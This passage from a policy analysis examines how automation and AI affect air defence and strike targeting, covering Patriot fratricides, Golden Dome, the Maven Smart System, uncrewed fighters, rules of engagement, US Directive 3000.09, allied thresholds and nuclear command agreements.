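The Patriot also has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode. According to Scharre, the battery that shot down the Navy F/A-18 in April 2003 was in automatic mode. When a false ballistic missile appeared on the display, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready" without meaning to fire. In automatic mode, the system needed no further command once the launchers were ready, and it fired. The crew could have vetoed the launch but lost that chance because they misunderstood which mode the system was in.

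Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) stresses that newer systems are trained, not programmed, and may behave unpredictably in conditions their training did not cover. The policy group worries about proposals to extend autonomous targeting from air defence, where the limits are narrow, to cities and ground warfare. Programmed systems can also be unsafe, as the Patriot was when its hand-written criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a Tornado. But an investigator can find a bad rule and narrow it. If a neural network makes the same mistake, engineers have to retrain it on more examples and then test it again for new errors.

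Some offensive weapons also work by fixed rules. Israel's Harpy, a loitering drone, dives at radars whose signals match a stored list. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* lists South Korea and India among the countries that have received it. With the original fire-and-forget version, the last human decision is the launch, so anyone worried about hitting an early-warning radar must raise the concern before then.

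### Tracking and identification

When two radars and a satellite each report an object near an air base, sensor fusion software decides whether they have detected one aircraft or several. In a crowded sky, it makes too many of these decisions for anyone to approve each one, and the operator sees only the finished track. If the software wrongly merges an airliner with a nearby fighter, the display may hide the disagreement between sensors that would have given a careful operator a reason to wait.

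The US Army's Integrated Battle Command System, which it declared operational in 2023, connects radars and launchers that used to work separately, so a battery can fire using another unit's data. In March 2025 the Army planned to add AI to its fire control, according to Major General Frank Lozano, who then oversaw its missile programmes (Defense News, *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome*, 2025).

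1. The Army lists everything that operators do at each terminal.
2. It identifies the data behind each action.
3. It writes down how a person gets from the data to a decision.
4. Programmers turn that into algorithms.
5. At set trigger points, the software has to recognise that it lacks the authority to decide, and pass the decision to a person.

The trigger points are the main safeguard, and they depend on the software classifying the object correctly. A rule that sends decisions about aircraft to a person would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot had labelled it a missile. A better trigger might respond to disagreement between sensors or to an unusual flight path, regardless of how the software labels the object.

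India's Akashteer network also connects army radars and air-defence units so that they share one picture. Kreps reports that India deployed it in 2024, before fully writing down the procedures for its use. The Indian army has said that one benefit is being able to delegate engagement authority to front-line units, so here better information is meant to move the decision away from headquarters. After the fighting of May 2025, the Indian government said Akashteer had stopped every incoming projectile. That is hard to reconcile with the military's admission that several air bases suffered limited damage. Official descriptions call the network AI-driven but do not specify how much relies on machine learning and how much only automates reporting.

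Ukraine's Delta system combines drone, satellite and other sensor data, and its developers have added automated target recognition during the war. Kreps says updates arrive within days. Fast updates help when the enemy changes tactics every week, but operators who have learned where the software tends to fail may find that the next version fails elsewhere.

Allies can also use similar software differently. NATO officials at the Sigonella air base in Italy have acknowledged that members apply different confidence thresholds, meaning how certain the software must be before they act on its reports. Suppose one ally accepts odds of 9 to 1 that a track is hostile and another requires 99 to 1. With the weaker sensors in the earlier worked example, the first would reach its threshold after 28 seconds on average and the second after 72. For about 44 seconds, two crews with the same data would differ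 on whether they had grounds to fire, and the aircraft's owner could not know which crew the aircraft was approaching.

### Golden Dome and the choice of interceptor

Golden Dome is the missile shield the United States is building over its own territory. It would connect existing systems such as Aegis and Patriot with new sensors and, if they prove affordable, interceptors in orbit. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said in August 2026 that AI would mainly combine the sensor data, which may come from military, commercial, allied or civil sources. According to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026), he also wants it to help choose the best weapon for each threat, control the engagement and assess the result. Civil data could be especially useful for avoiding mistakes, because a flight plan shows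 an aircraft's intended route, which an air-defence crew can't get from another radar.

Guetlein wants operators to be able to set automation anywhere "from none to fully automated". In September he said that people could approve everything in peacetime, and that the system could shift towards automation as a threat accelerated. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that other senior military leaders also see a key role for AI. *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (Sherman, 2025) reports that Lisa Porter, a former Pentagon research official, believes hypersonic and massed missile attacks require a command system that decides without human input.

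The arithmetic supports Porter on individual shots. A long-range missile burns its engines for only a few minutes, and some of the planned orbital interceptors would have to hit it during that time. If 300 missiles were launched at once and their engines burned for three minutes, an officer approving each interception would have 0.6 seconds per missile. But the officer could instead approve one response to the whole attack, and would have more time to decide if the satellites reported the launches earlier.

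Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support Golden Dome but think its leaders have left the hardest question open. They ask who decides that a threat has accelerated, which engagements the software must refuse, and what happens if an enemy learns what makes operators increase the automation. They found government contracts for interceptors and launches, but none for the rules connecting a sensor to a weapon. Their model is Israel's public warning system, which can sound an alarm within seconds without human approval because officials wrote the rules beforehand and have used them in thousands of real attacks. The comparison shows the value of preparation but understates the risk, because a false launch destroys something rather than sending people to shelters, as a false siren does.

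Increasing automation is easier to defend during a real mass attack, when most tracks are hostile and few carry people. The danger is increasing it too early, when officers expect an attack that has not come. Crews in past incidents made their worst mistakes in that state of mind, and a commander who shared it would hand the decision to software just when a second human opinion was most useful. Gopalaswamy and Dant also mention tracks that could be either a launch or debris. A rocket carrying a satellite is a worse case, because an interceptor fired at it by mistake might destroy it close to the rival's own territory.

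None of this is in service yet. Guetlein called the result of an autumn 2025 test a "bullseye hit" and told Defense Daily that it proved the approach to command and control. One hit on a test target is weak evidence of how the system would perform against a raid with decoys. A second test took place at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2026. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the two tests were designed to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, over the longest ranges the military had ever tried. Nine companies are helping to develop the command network. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that crews are preparing the first sites for a summer 2028 deadline, and that in November the programme was still using money from the previous year's budget.

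Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reports that the command system may later spread to American forces overseas. Identifying threats would be harder there, because an unidentified aircraft near an airport on the Persian Gulf has many more innocent explanations than a ballistic missile heading for Ohio.

### Planning strikes with Maven

Machine learning has gone furthest in strike planning. Project Maven began in 2017 with software that picked out objects in drone video so analysts didn't have to watch it sixteen hours a day. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, puts intelligence and targeting on a shared display and has more than 50,000 users.

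In *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that in the war with Iran, Maven and a related data platform had within weeks enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, says that AI tools summarised intelligence, helped to rank targets and built strike packages, the groups of aircraft and weapons assigned to a mission. Lyngaas, writing for CNN, reports that commercial models such as Anthropic's Claude searched the data and flagged possible targets for commanders.

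The claims about speed do not agree. Stanley also states that the time needed to synchronise targeting fell from weeks to hours, while the Lowy Institute commentary puts the gain at tenfold. A cut from one day to one minute would be a 1,440-fold gain. The figures probably describe different parts of the work, perhaps finding an object, coordinating a day's strikes and approving a target. Only the approval time shows how long a person had to reject a target, and nobody has published it.

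Thirteen thousand targets could have been checked without rushing if there were enough reviewers. The war began on 28 February and Stanley spoke on 14 May, so the average was about 170 targets a day. A hundred reviewers working eight hours a day could have spent more than four hours on each target, while three or four officers working the same hours would have had about ten minutes. Outsiders can't tell which case is closer to what happened without knowing how many people checked the targets, or whether they looked at anything besides Maven's own display.

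Commanders say AI supports the steps from finding a target to striking it but does not control them, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. Congress has had trouble confirming that. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used* reports that Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, was asked whether a person always approves a strike. "I don't have that kind of fidelity into it," he said, adding that he was not looking for such detail.

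An American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 175 people, most of them children. Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, reports that Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had checked the target. A New York Times report attributed the strike to an American targeting mistake. Such a mistake could come from old data, software or the people who approved the strike, and the available accounts do not establish that AI chose the school.

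Stanley gives no accuracy figure for Maven, although he says advanced AI is often more accurate than an analyst alone. If 1% of 13,000 targets were wrong, forces would have struck about 130 wrong targets. In a counter-air campaign, the targets Maven identifies correctly could carry a greater escalation risk than the ones it gets wrong. Maven might correctly find a radar within seconds, but it can't show that the radar is also used to detect nuclear missiles unless someone has entered that information.

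### Armed aircraft without pilots

In August 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program could make turns that would injure a human pilot. It also had perfect information about its opponent's position, and no one had to determine whether the opponent was an enemy.

Tests with real aircraft followed. In September 2023 an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, flew against a crewed F-16 over California. Safety pilots were aboard but did not need to take over. DARPA announced the test the following April but did not say which aircraft had won. In 2025 the Swedish company Saab let software from the German firm Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter. The software manoeuvred the aircraft for long-range combat against another Gripen and recommended when to fire, but the pilot made the decision.

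Uncrewed fighters meant to accompany crewed ones are at a similar stage. In the United States, General Atomics' design first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October. That November, Turkey's Kızılelma destroyed a jet-powered target with a radar-guided missile, which its maker, Baykar, called a world first. In December, an Australian-built MQ-28 Ghost Bat shot down a target drone over South Australia. Its maker, Boeing, said the aircraft adjusted its own position but the crew of an E-7A surveillance aircraft authorised it to fire.

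These are achievements in flying and in guiding missiles, but they are little evidence of how well AI can identify targets, since the targets were drones sent up for the purpose and no airliners were nearby. The makers have not said how long the authorising crew had to decide. An officer can make a judgement after watching the target for several minutes, but can do little except trust the software if the request arrives ten seconds before the shot. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, said in July 2026 that trust between operators and these aircraft would depend on simulations and exercises.

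China has published less about its tests. In 2023 the South China Morning Post reported on a paper by Chinese researchers describing a dogfight between two small real drones, one flown by AI and one by a person on the ground. The AI won in about 90 seconds. Like the American simulation, the dogfight tested manoeuvre, and the human had the added handicap of a remote view. China displayed several large uncrewed combat aircraft at its military parade in September 2025, which shows investment but not how autonomous the aircraft are.

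Russia has provided the clearest example of what can happen when people lose control of a combat drone. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down one of Russia's own S-70 heavy combat drones over Ukraine, apparently because its operators could no longer control it and did not want Ukraine to capture it. Shooting it down was the only way left to stop it. A drone that lost its link near a rival's border might cross before anyone could shoot it down, and the rival would see an armed aircraft coming even if its owner had not meant to send it.

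The Pentagon is also testing larger groups of drones. Stanley describes Swarm Forge, a programme that develops semi-autonomous swarms, and says the department wants AI to coordinate large numbers of drones and support the people using them. One person can't steer a hundred drones individually, so orders have to apply to the whole group, and any veto probably will too.

### Saturation, small crews and the September hearing

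Advocates of faster systems point out that defenders already face drones in large numbers, and that a crew that fires an expensive missile at each one may run out before the attack ends. At an Air Force conference on 14 September 2026, Michael Hiatt of the counter-drone company Epirus argued that the officer in charge worries more about ammunition than about cost. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Claire Barrett, 2026) reports that Hiatt wants people to approve the system's actions at first, but ultimately expects them to start the process and then stay out of it. Colton Wood of Digital Force Technologies said that defenders who do not evolve will always be reacting to attackers.

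Staffing is another reason. An Army launcher normally needs a crew of two or three, and Lozano wanted some of Golden Dome's launchers to go weeks without a visit. A representative of the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton told Defense One (2025) that AI could cut the people needed for fire control from a dozen to "two men in a can", who would supervise instead of approving each step. The forecast comes from a company with a contract to develop interceptors for the shield. Past incidents suggest that a larger crew is valuable because there is more chance that someone will notice signs that an aircraft is not attacking, such as that it is climbing.

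Delay can lead to deaths, as the attack on Tower 22 showed. Gopalaswamy and Dant add the example of the drones that flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights in December 2023. Personnel at the base detected the drones but could not determine their purpose, and nobody had authority to act. Faster software would not have given anyone that authority. Holding fire over a populated area was also a reasonable choice while the drones were only observing.

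Speakers at the Air Force conference also warned of reckless enemy AI agents with less human oversight. The fear may be justified, but rivals can make the same argument about the United States. A Chinese planner who reads that Golden Dome will have a fully automated setting cannot know when the Americans will use it.

Two days after the conference, critics testified in Washington at a hearing on military AI in general, hosted by a Democrat and a Republican from the House of Representatives. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. Their central warning, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics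 warn*, was that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. In a June briefing, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch warns that armed forces are rapidly bringing AI into decisions about targets, how much force to use and how much civilian harm to accept.

Critics worry that a person may approve every strike and still not control the result, if the software has chosen what that person sees and the next request is already waiting. *Losing the Loop*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's National Defense University, describes a similar process in which automation bias grows as systems prove fast and consistent, and human authority shifts back to the designers and to the commanders who authorise the system's use. Responsibility for a bad result then becomes harder to assign.

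The two sides are partly arguing about different decisions. The crew of a ship with a missile 20 seconds away has to rely on rules written earlier, and the critics have not shown how a longer human check would help them. A planner targeting a command post or a fixed radar usually has hours, because the target will not move. An attacker who cuts that time to seconds does so by choice, and the critics have the stronger case there. Mobile launchers fall in between, because they may leave, but missing one is usually less dangerous than failing to stop an incoming missile.

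Published performance figures mostly measure speed and scale, except in the DASH trials, where the plans were scored as well as timed. Indian officials reportedly claimed 94% accuracy, but that figure remains unexplained. The published results of the aircraft tests are single hits on prepared targets. For Maven, the most useful missing figures are how many proposed targets the reviewers rejected and how long the reviews took. If the reviewers rejected almost none, either the software was excellent or they had stopped checking the proposals. The Pentagon could find out which by including false targets in a training exercise.

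## Rules meant to keep time for judgement

Strike planners and air-defence crews need different rules because they have very different amounts of time to decide. Some rules limit who may fire or which targets software may fire at. Others rule out certain targets or make it safer to wait. Governments have also made agreements, but the best-known ones cover nuclear weapons, and a crisis in the air could begin long before anyone considers using one.

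### Who may fire, and at what

American and NATO air-defence units normally work under one of three settings, which commanders can change as the danger grows.

| Setting | What a crew may shoot at | An airliner that does not answer the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Attackers, in self-defence, or a target a superior orders it to engage | Safe unless it appears to attack |
| Weapons tight | Objects it has identified as hostile | Safe unless the crew misidentifies it |
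| Weapons free | Anything it has not identified as friendly | At risk |

A commander can tie both the setting and the rank of the officer who must approve a shot to the alert level. General Guetlein's plan for Golden Dome follows the same idea, and the earlier base-rate arithmetic supports it.

The weakness is that commanders may raise the alert too early, which would loosen the standard of proof while nearly every track is still harmless. Waiting until two kinds of sensor had confirmed incoming weapons would be safer, but crews would then face the first salvo under peacetime rules.

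Crews also need to know what to do if time runs out while a track is still ambiguous. Suppose an attacker would kill 37 people, as on the Stark, and an innocent track is an airliner carrying 290, like Flight 655. If 1 track in 200 is hostile, holding fire would kill an average of 0.2 people per ambiguous track and firing would kill about 289. In a war where half the tracks are hostile, the averages are 18.5 for holding fire and 145 for firing. If the authorities in that war have closed the airspace, and an innocent track is instead a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing would kill an average of only one. The calculation leaves out retaliation, but it suggests that commanders should close the airspace, which Iran failed to do in 2020, before they loosen the rules for firing.

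Commanders can also let software fire at missiles by itself but require a person to approve any shot at a crewed aircraft. American doctrine already goes some way towards this by giving low-level units more freedom against missiles and drones. The software may misclassify an aircraft as a missile, but basing permission to fire on the target's speed instead of its classification would help. No crewed aircraft in service flies at 1,000 m/s, so software could fire at the fast missile in the earlier example, which leaves a crew only 25 seconds. The slow missile flies at about the speed of an airliner, so a person would have to approve the shot, with up to 100 seconds to check the target.

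A target's speed is an imperfect guide to how much time a crew has to decide. A slow missile that flies low and first appears at 15 km leaves only 40 seconds, and drones may arrive by the dozen, which leaves less time for each. A speed rule also would not have saved either of the aircraft that Patriot units shot down in 2003. A crew chose to fire at the Tornado, and the F/A-18 was shot down because the display showed a false ballistic missile, which would have passed any test of speed. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the object might have caught the false missile.

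### Limits on where, when and what to strike

Weapons that search for their own targets, such as drones that attack radars, need limits on area and time. Before launch, an officer draws a box on the map and sets a time after which the drone must stop searching. A drone that flies at 50 m/s for an hour can reach any radar within 180 km. If it has to stop after ten minutes, it can reach only those within 30 km. That area is 36 times smaller, so the officer is much more likely to know which radars are inside it.

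The limits restrict where a weapon searches but not what it finds there. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a swarm sent to attack a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one. A battery of mobile missile launchers would pose the same problem. Jamming could also mislead a drone about whether it is still inside its permitted area.

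Excluding nuclear-related sites from target lists most directly addresses Posen's argument about blinding a nuclear power. Intelligence officers mark the early-warning radars, nuclear command posts and storage sites, and planning software is set not to propose them unless a named senior official lifts the restriction. This moves the decision to people who know what else a radar is used for, and gives them days to make it. American doctrine already allows commanders to restrict such targets because of escalation concerns, but there is no good test of whether these restrictions prevent escalation. Striking such a site does not always bring disaster, since Russia did not use nuclear weapons after Ukraine hit its warning radars.

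Ukraine defended those strikes by saying that Russia was using the radars against it, which is also the strongest objection to a complete ban. An enemy that knew certain sites were exempt could direct its conventional war from them, and the restraint would endanger the attacker's pilots. A ban is easier to justify for sites with only a nuclear role. For an Iskander launcher or a radar with both nuclear and conventional roles, requiring approval at the highest level makes more sense, though the launcher will sometimes have left before approval arrives.

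### Shelters and dispersal

Passive defence reduces the need to hurry. In the earlier first-strike example, if shelters, decoys and spare runways cut the loss from being hit first from 400 to 100, the threshold for attacking would rise from 20% to 50%. A commander whose aircraft can survive a hit can also keep the air-defence unit at "weapons tight" for longer.

Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers supports this. Small drones did so much damage partly because the bombers were parked in the open. Shelters offer less protection against better weapons. In 1991 coalition aircraft destroyed many of Iraq's hardened shelters with precision bombs. Shelters are also expensive and don't protect nearby cities. Dispersing aircraft is cheaper, but if a government waits for a crisis to do it, a rival may think it is preparing to attack. It is safer to build shelters and practise dispersal in peacetime.

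### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets several limits on weapon software. The policy, first issued in 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Officials have deliberately left that phrase flexible. Just Security cites a 2016 American statement to the United Nations that the right level depends on the situation.

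The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not.

Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The officials must confirm, among other things, that the weapon will finish an attack within the area and time its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the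 waivers. Legislation reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would require the defence secretary to give notice of waivers.

Air defence gets an exemption. A weapon can skip the senior review if it meets all of these conditions:

1. An operator supervises it and can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.
2. It selects and attacks only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.
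3. It defends a base with people on it, or a crewed ship, aircraft or vehicle.
4. It is meant to intercept an attack that leaves little time or that could overwhelm the defences.

Supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels are also exempt. The exemption makes sense for a ship under missile attack, but supervision guarantees little deliberation when the operator has only three seconds. The directive does not mention crewed aircraft, which are equipment with people inside, so the word "materiel" does not clearly forbid automatic fire at them. The defence can also be networked, with the weapon far from the base it protects. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a Pentagon memo meant to speed up the buying and fielding of weapons against drones, so the exemption may soon cover many more weapons.

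Strict rules can lead to deaths, but so can unsafe weapons. The directive's drafters accepted that some risk of error is necessary, writing that reducing failures does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre recalls that after the second Patriot shootdown of 2003, the American military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. Iraq fired few missiles, so the loss mattered little, but against a stronger enemy it could have left troops exposed to missile attack. Scharre argues that slow bureaucracies and buying procedures delay the adoption of AI more than safety policies do.

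The directive covers only weapon systems, which is its largest gap for offensive counter-air operations. Software like Maven, which proposes targets for people to approve, seems to fall outside it, even though its proposed targets may include early-warning radars. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software linking sensors to strikes should count as a weapon system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House plan that would instead require Pentagon guidelines for software that recommends targets or helps to plan operations. The House plan is more modest and probably easier to apply, because a planning tool does not need the same tests as a missile.

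In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies.

Congress may write some of the rules into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a committee draft, finished on 10 June, that would codify the reviews and require manual controls and records of how software chose its targets. It would also prohibit using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The most useful part for research on speed is a database of failures and near misses, which the public record largely lacks. The draft gives more work to the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the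 administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

### Allies with different thresholds

A network shared by several countries can't follow all their rules at once if the rules differ. Oktenli (2026), in *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, imagines three NATO allies using the same system. The first wants a person to authorise every engagement. The second allows automatic fire within an approved area, and the third treats the same shot as routine self-defence. The example reflects real differences. Germany's governing parties agreed in 2021 to reject lethal weapons that work entirely without human control, while American policy permits them subject to human judgement.

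If the system fires under the loosest rule, a cautious ally may be drawn into a clash its own rules would have prevented. It may also be unclear whether responsibility lies with the country that owned the launcher, the country whose radar found the target, or the commander who set up the network. Oktenli doubts that the coalition commander can resolve this, since the system may act before a commander can. That is true of an individual shot, but the commander could still choose the threshold beforehand.

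Oktenli proposes that, before the system enters service, each government declare its threshold in a form the software can read. The system would apply the strictest threshold and record which one it used, and allies would practise handling disagreements during exercises. This rule is clear and would protect cautious governments. But in a mass missile attack, the most cautious member could prevent the network from defending everyone else, and an enemy that knew this would have a reason to attack in large numbers. A compromise would be to apply the strictest threshold to crewed aircraft and to strikes on enemy territory, and let the country under attack set the threshold for missiles heading towards it.

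### Promises about nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired American general, welcomes the statement but notes that it is not binding. Shanahan also sees no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal launch decisions. If no state does, the two leaders gave up little, though the promise might restrain their successors.

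The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI more broadly. It calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential uses, for training that reduces automation bias, and for ways to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. Horowitz counts sixty endorsers and credits the declaration with starting to build shared norms, but China and Russia have not endorsed it. It is not binding, and its standards are too general to specify how long an air-defence crew should wait.

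The published version does not mention nuclear weapons, but Shanahan reports that an earlier draft included a request for governments to keep human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" could have covered the sensors and software used to warn leaders of an attack. Britain, France and the United States had used the same quoted phrase in a 2022 paper to the United Nations, but that paper does not mention AI.

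Even the broader wording would not prevent a crisis that began with conventional air attacks.

1. Software finds an enemy's air-defence radars, and a commander approves the list within minutes.
2. The strikes destroy two radars that also give warning of nuclear missiles.
3. The enemy's officers treat the loss as a sign that a nuclear attack has begun.
4. Their president, with no AI involved in the decision, orders a launch.

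Everyone in this sequence could honestly say they had kept a promise of human control over nuclear weapons. The decisions that needed more time came earlier, when the commander approved the list and when the intelligence staff failed to mark the two radars.

AI can also affect nuclear decisions without being part of a nuclear system. Shanahan warns that leaders may not know that software in conventional sensors and intelligence systems has shaped their view of a crisis. He wants militaries to map those influences and to disclose when generative AI has contributed to an assessment used in planning for nuclear decisions. Disclosure would help a president ask better questions, though there may be no time to ask them in a crisis. It also requires each agency to know what AI its suppliers and allies have used.

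### Encounters, incidents and hotlines

Agreements on military conduct apply more directly to conventional air operations. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 obliged American and Soviet crews to avoid dangerous manoeuvres, to take care when aircraft approached, and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships and aircraft. The two navies met every year to discuss complaints. In 1985 John Lehman, then US Navy secretary, said incidents were far rarer than in the 1960s and early 1970s. Better relations may explain some of the early improvement, but the meetings continued through the tense first half of the 1980s.

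Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement on the same model. It would create a forum for rivals to share information about the deployment of military systems that use machine learning, and could build on existing American and Chinese talks about incidents at sea. Officers who had already described to their counterparts how a drone generally behaves would find it easier to explain a malfunction. But a government could also use the forum to pass off a deliberate shot as a software error.

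The United States and China have rules for encounters between their aircraft, with mixed results. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The two countries agreed on non-binding rules for encounters in 2014 and added a section on air encounters the next year. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts in two years, more than in the previous decade. The rules could not prevent intercepts that Beijing apparently wanted, since it objects to American surveillance near its coast. They may still have helped crews trying to avoid a collision.

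A hotline call is too slow to affect a shot that a crew must take within a minute, but it can still limit what follows, as one did between India and Pakistan in May 2025. However, the other side has to answer, and contact is most likely to fail during the disputes that make it necessary. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. China had also suspended talks on maritime incidents in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and the talks did not resume until 2024.

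### The UN talks of 2026

The United Nations has tried to agree on broader rules through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 4 September 2026, after three years of work, the convention's expert group on lethal autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 states agreed and that campaigners still accused leading countries of stalling. The result is a non-binding set of elements for a possible agreement.

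Support for going further has grown. Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, reported that 42 states wanted to start negotiating from the group's draft. By the following August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) put the number at more than 70. The convention's review conference, which Reaching Critical Will's *Seventh CCW Review Conference* lists for 16–20 November 2026, was to decide the next step. The convention works by consensus, so one state could block a treaty even if the conference approved negotiations.

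A treaty on autonomous weapons could restrict swarms and radar-hunting drones, which would reduce the risk of machines reacting to each other. It would probably do little to stop people from firing missiles in haste or approving target lists without reading them.

The UN has made even less progress on nuclear command. In late 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, but it is only a recommendation, and several nuclear-armed states voted against it. Shanahan thought that year that countries were unlikely to reach a formal agreement soon to keep AI out of launch decisions.

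### Restraint that a rival cannot check

A drone whose operator must approve each attack looks the same from outside as one that needs no approval. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to complete a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. A military could remove an approval requirement without any change visible to satellites. A government that honours an agreement on human control could therefore lose people while waiting for approval, and its rival might gain time by breaking the agreement.

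This is a strong objection to a treaty that relies on limiting software, but a weaker one to rules that help the side that adopts them. A military that stops shooting down its own aircraft benefits whatever its rival does. Rivals can also observe some forms of restraint. Satellites can photograph aircraft shelters, pilots can see how close another aircraft comes, and a government under attack knows which of its warning radars still work.

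Records could help after an incident. In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that militaries keep sealed records of each engagement and protect them with a cryptographic code. Any change to the record produces a different code. If a military handed over the code soon after each engagement, it could keep the record secret and open it later if a shot caused a crisis. The rival could then check that nobody had altered the record since the code was handed over, but not that the record was accurate to begin with.
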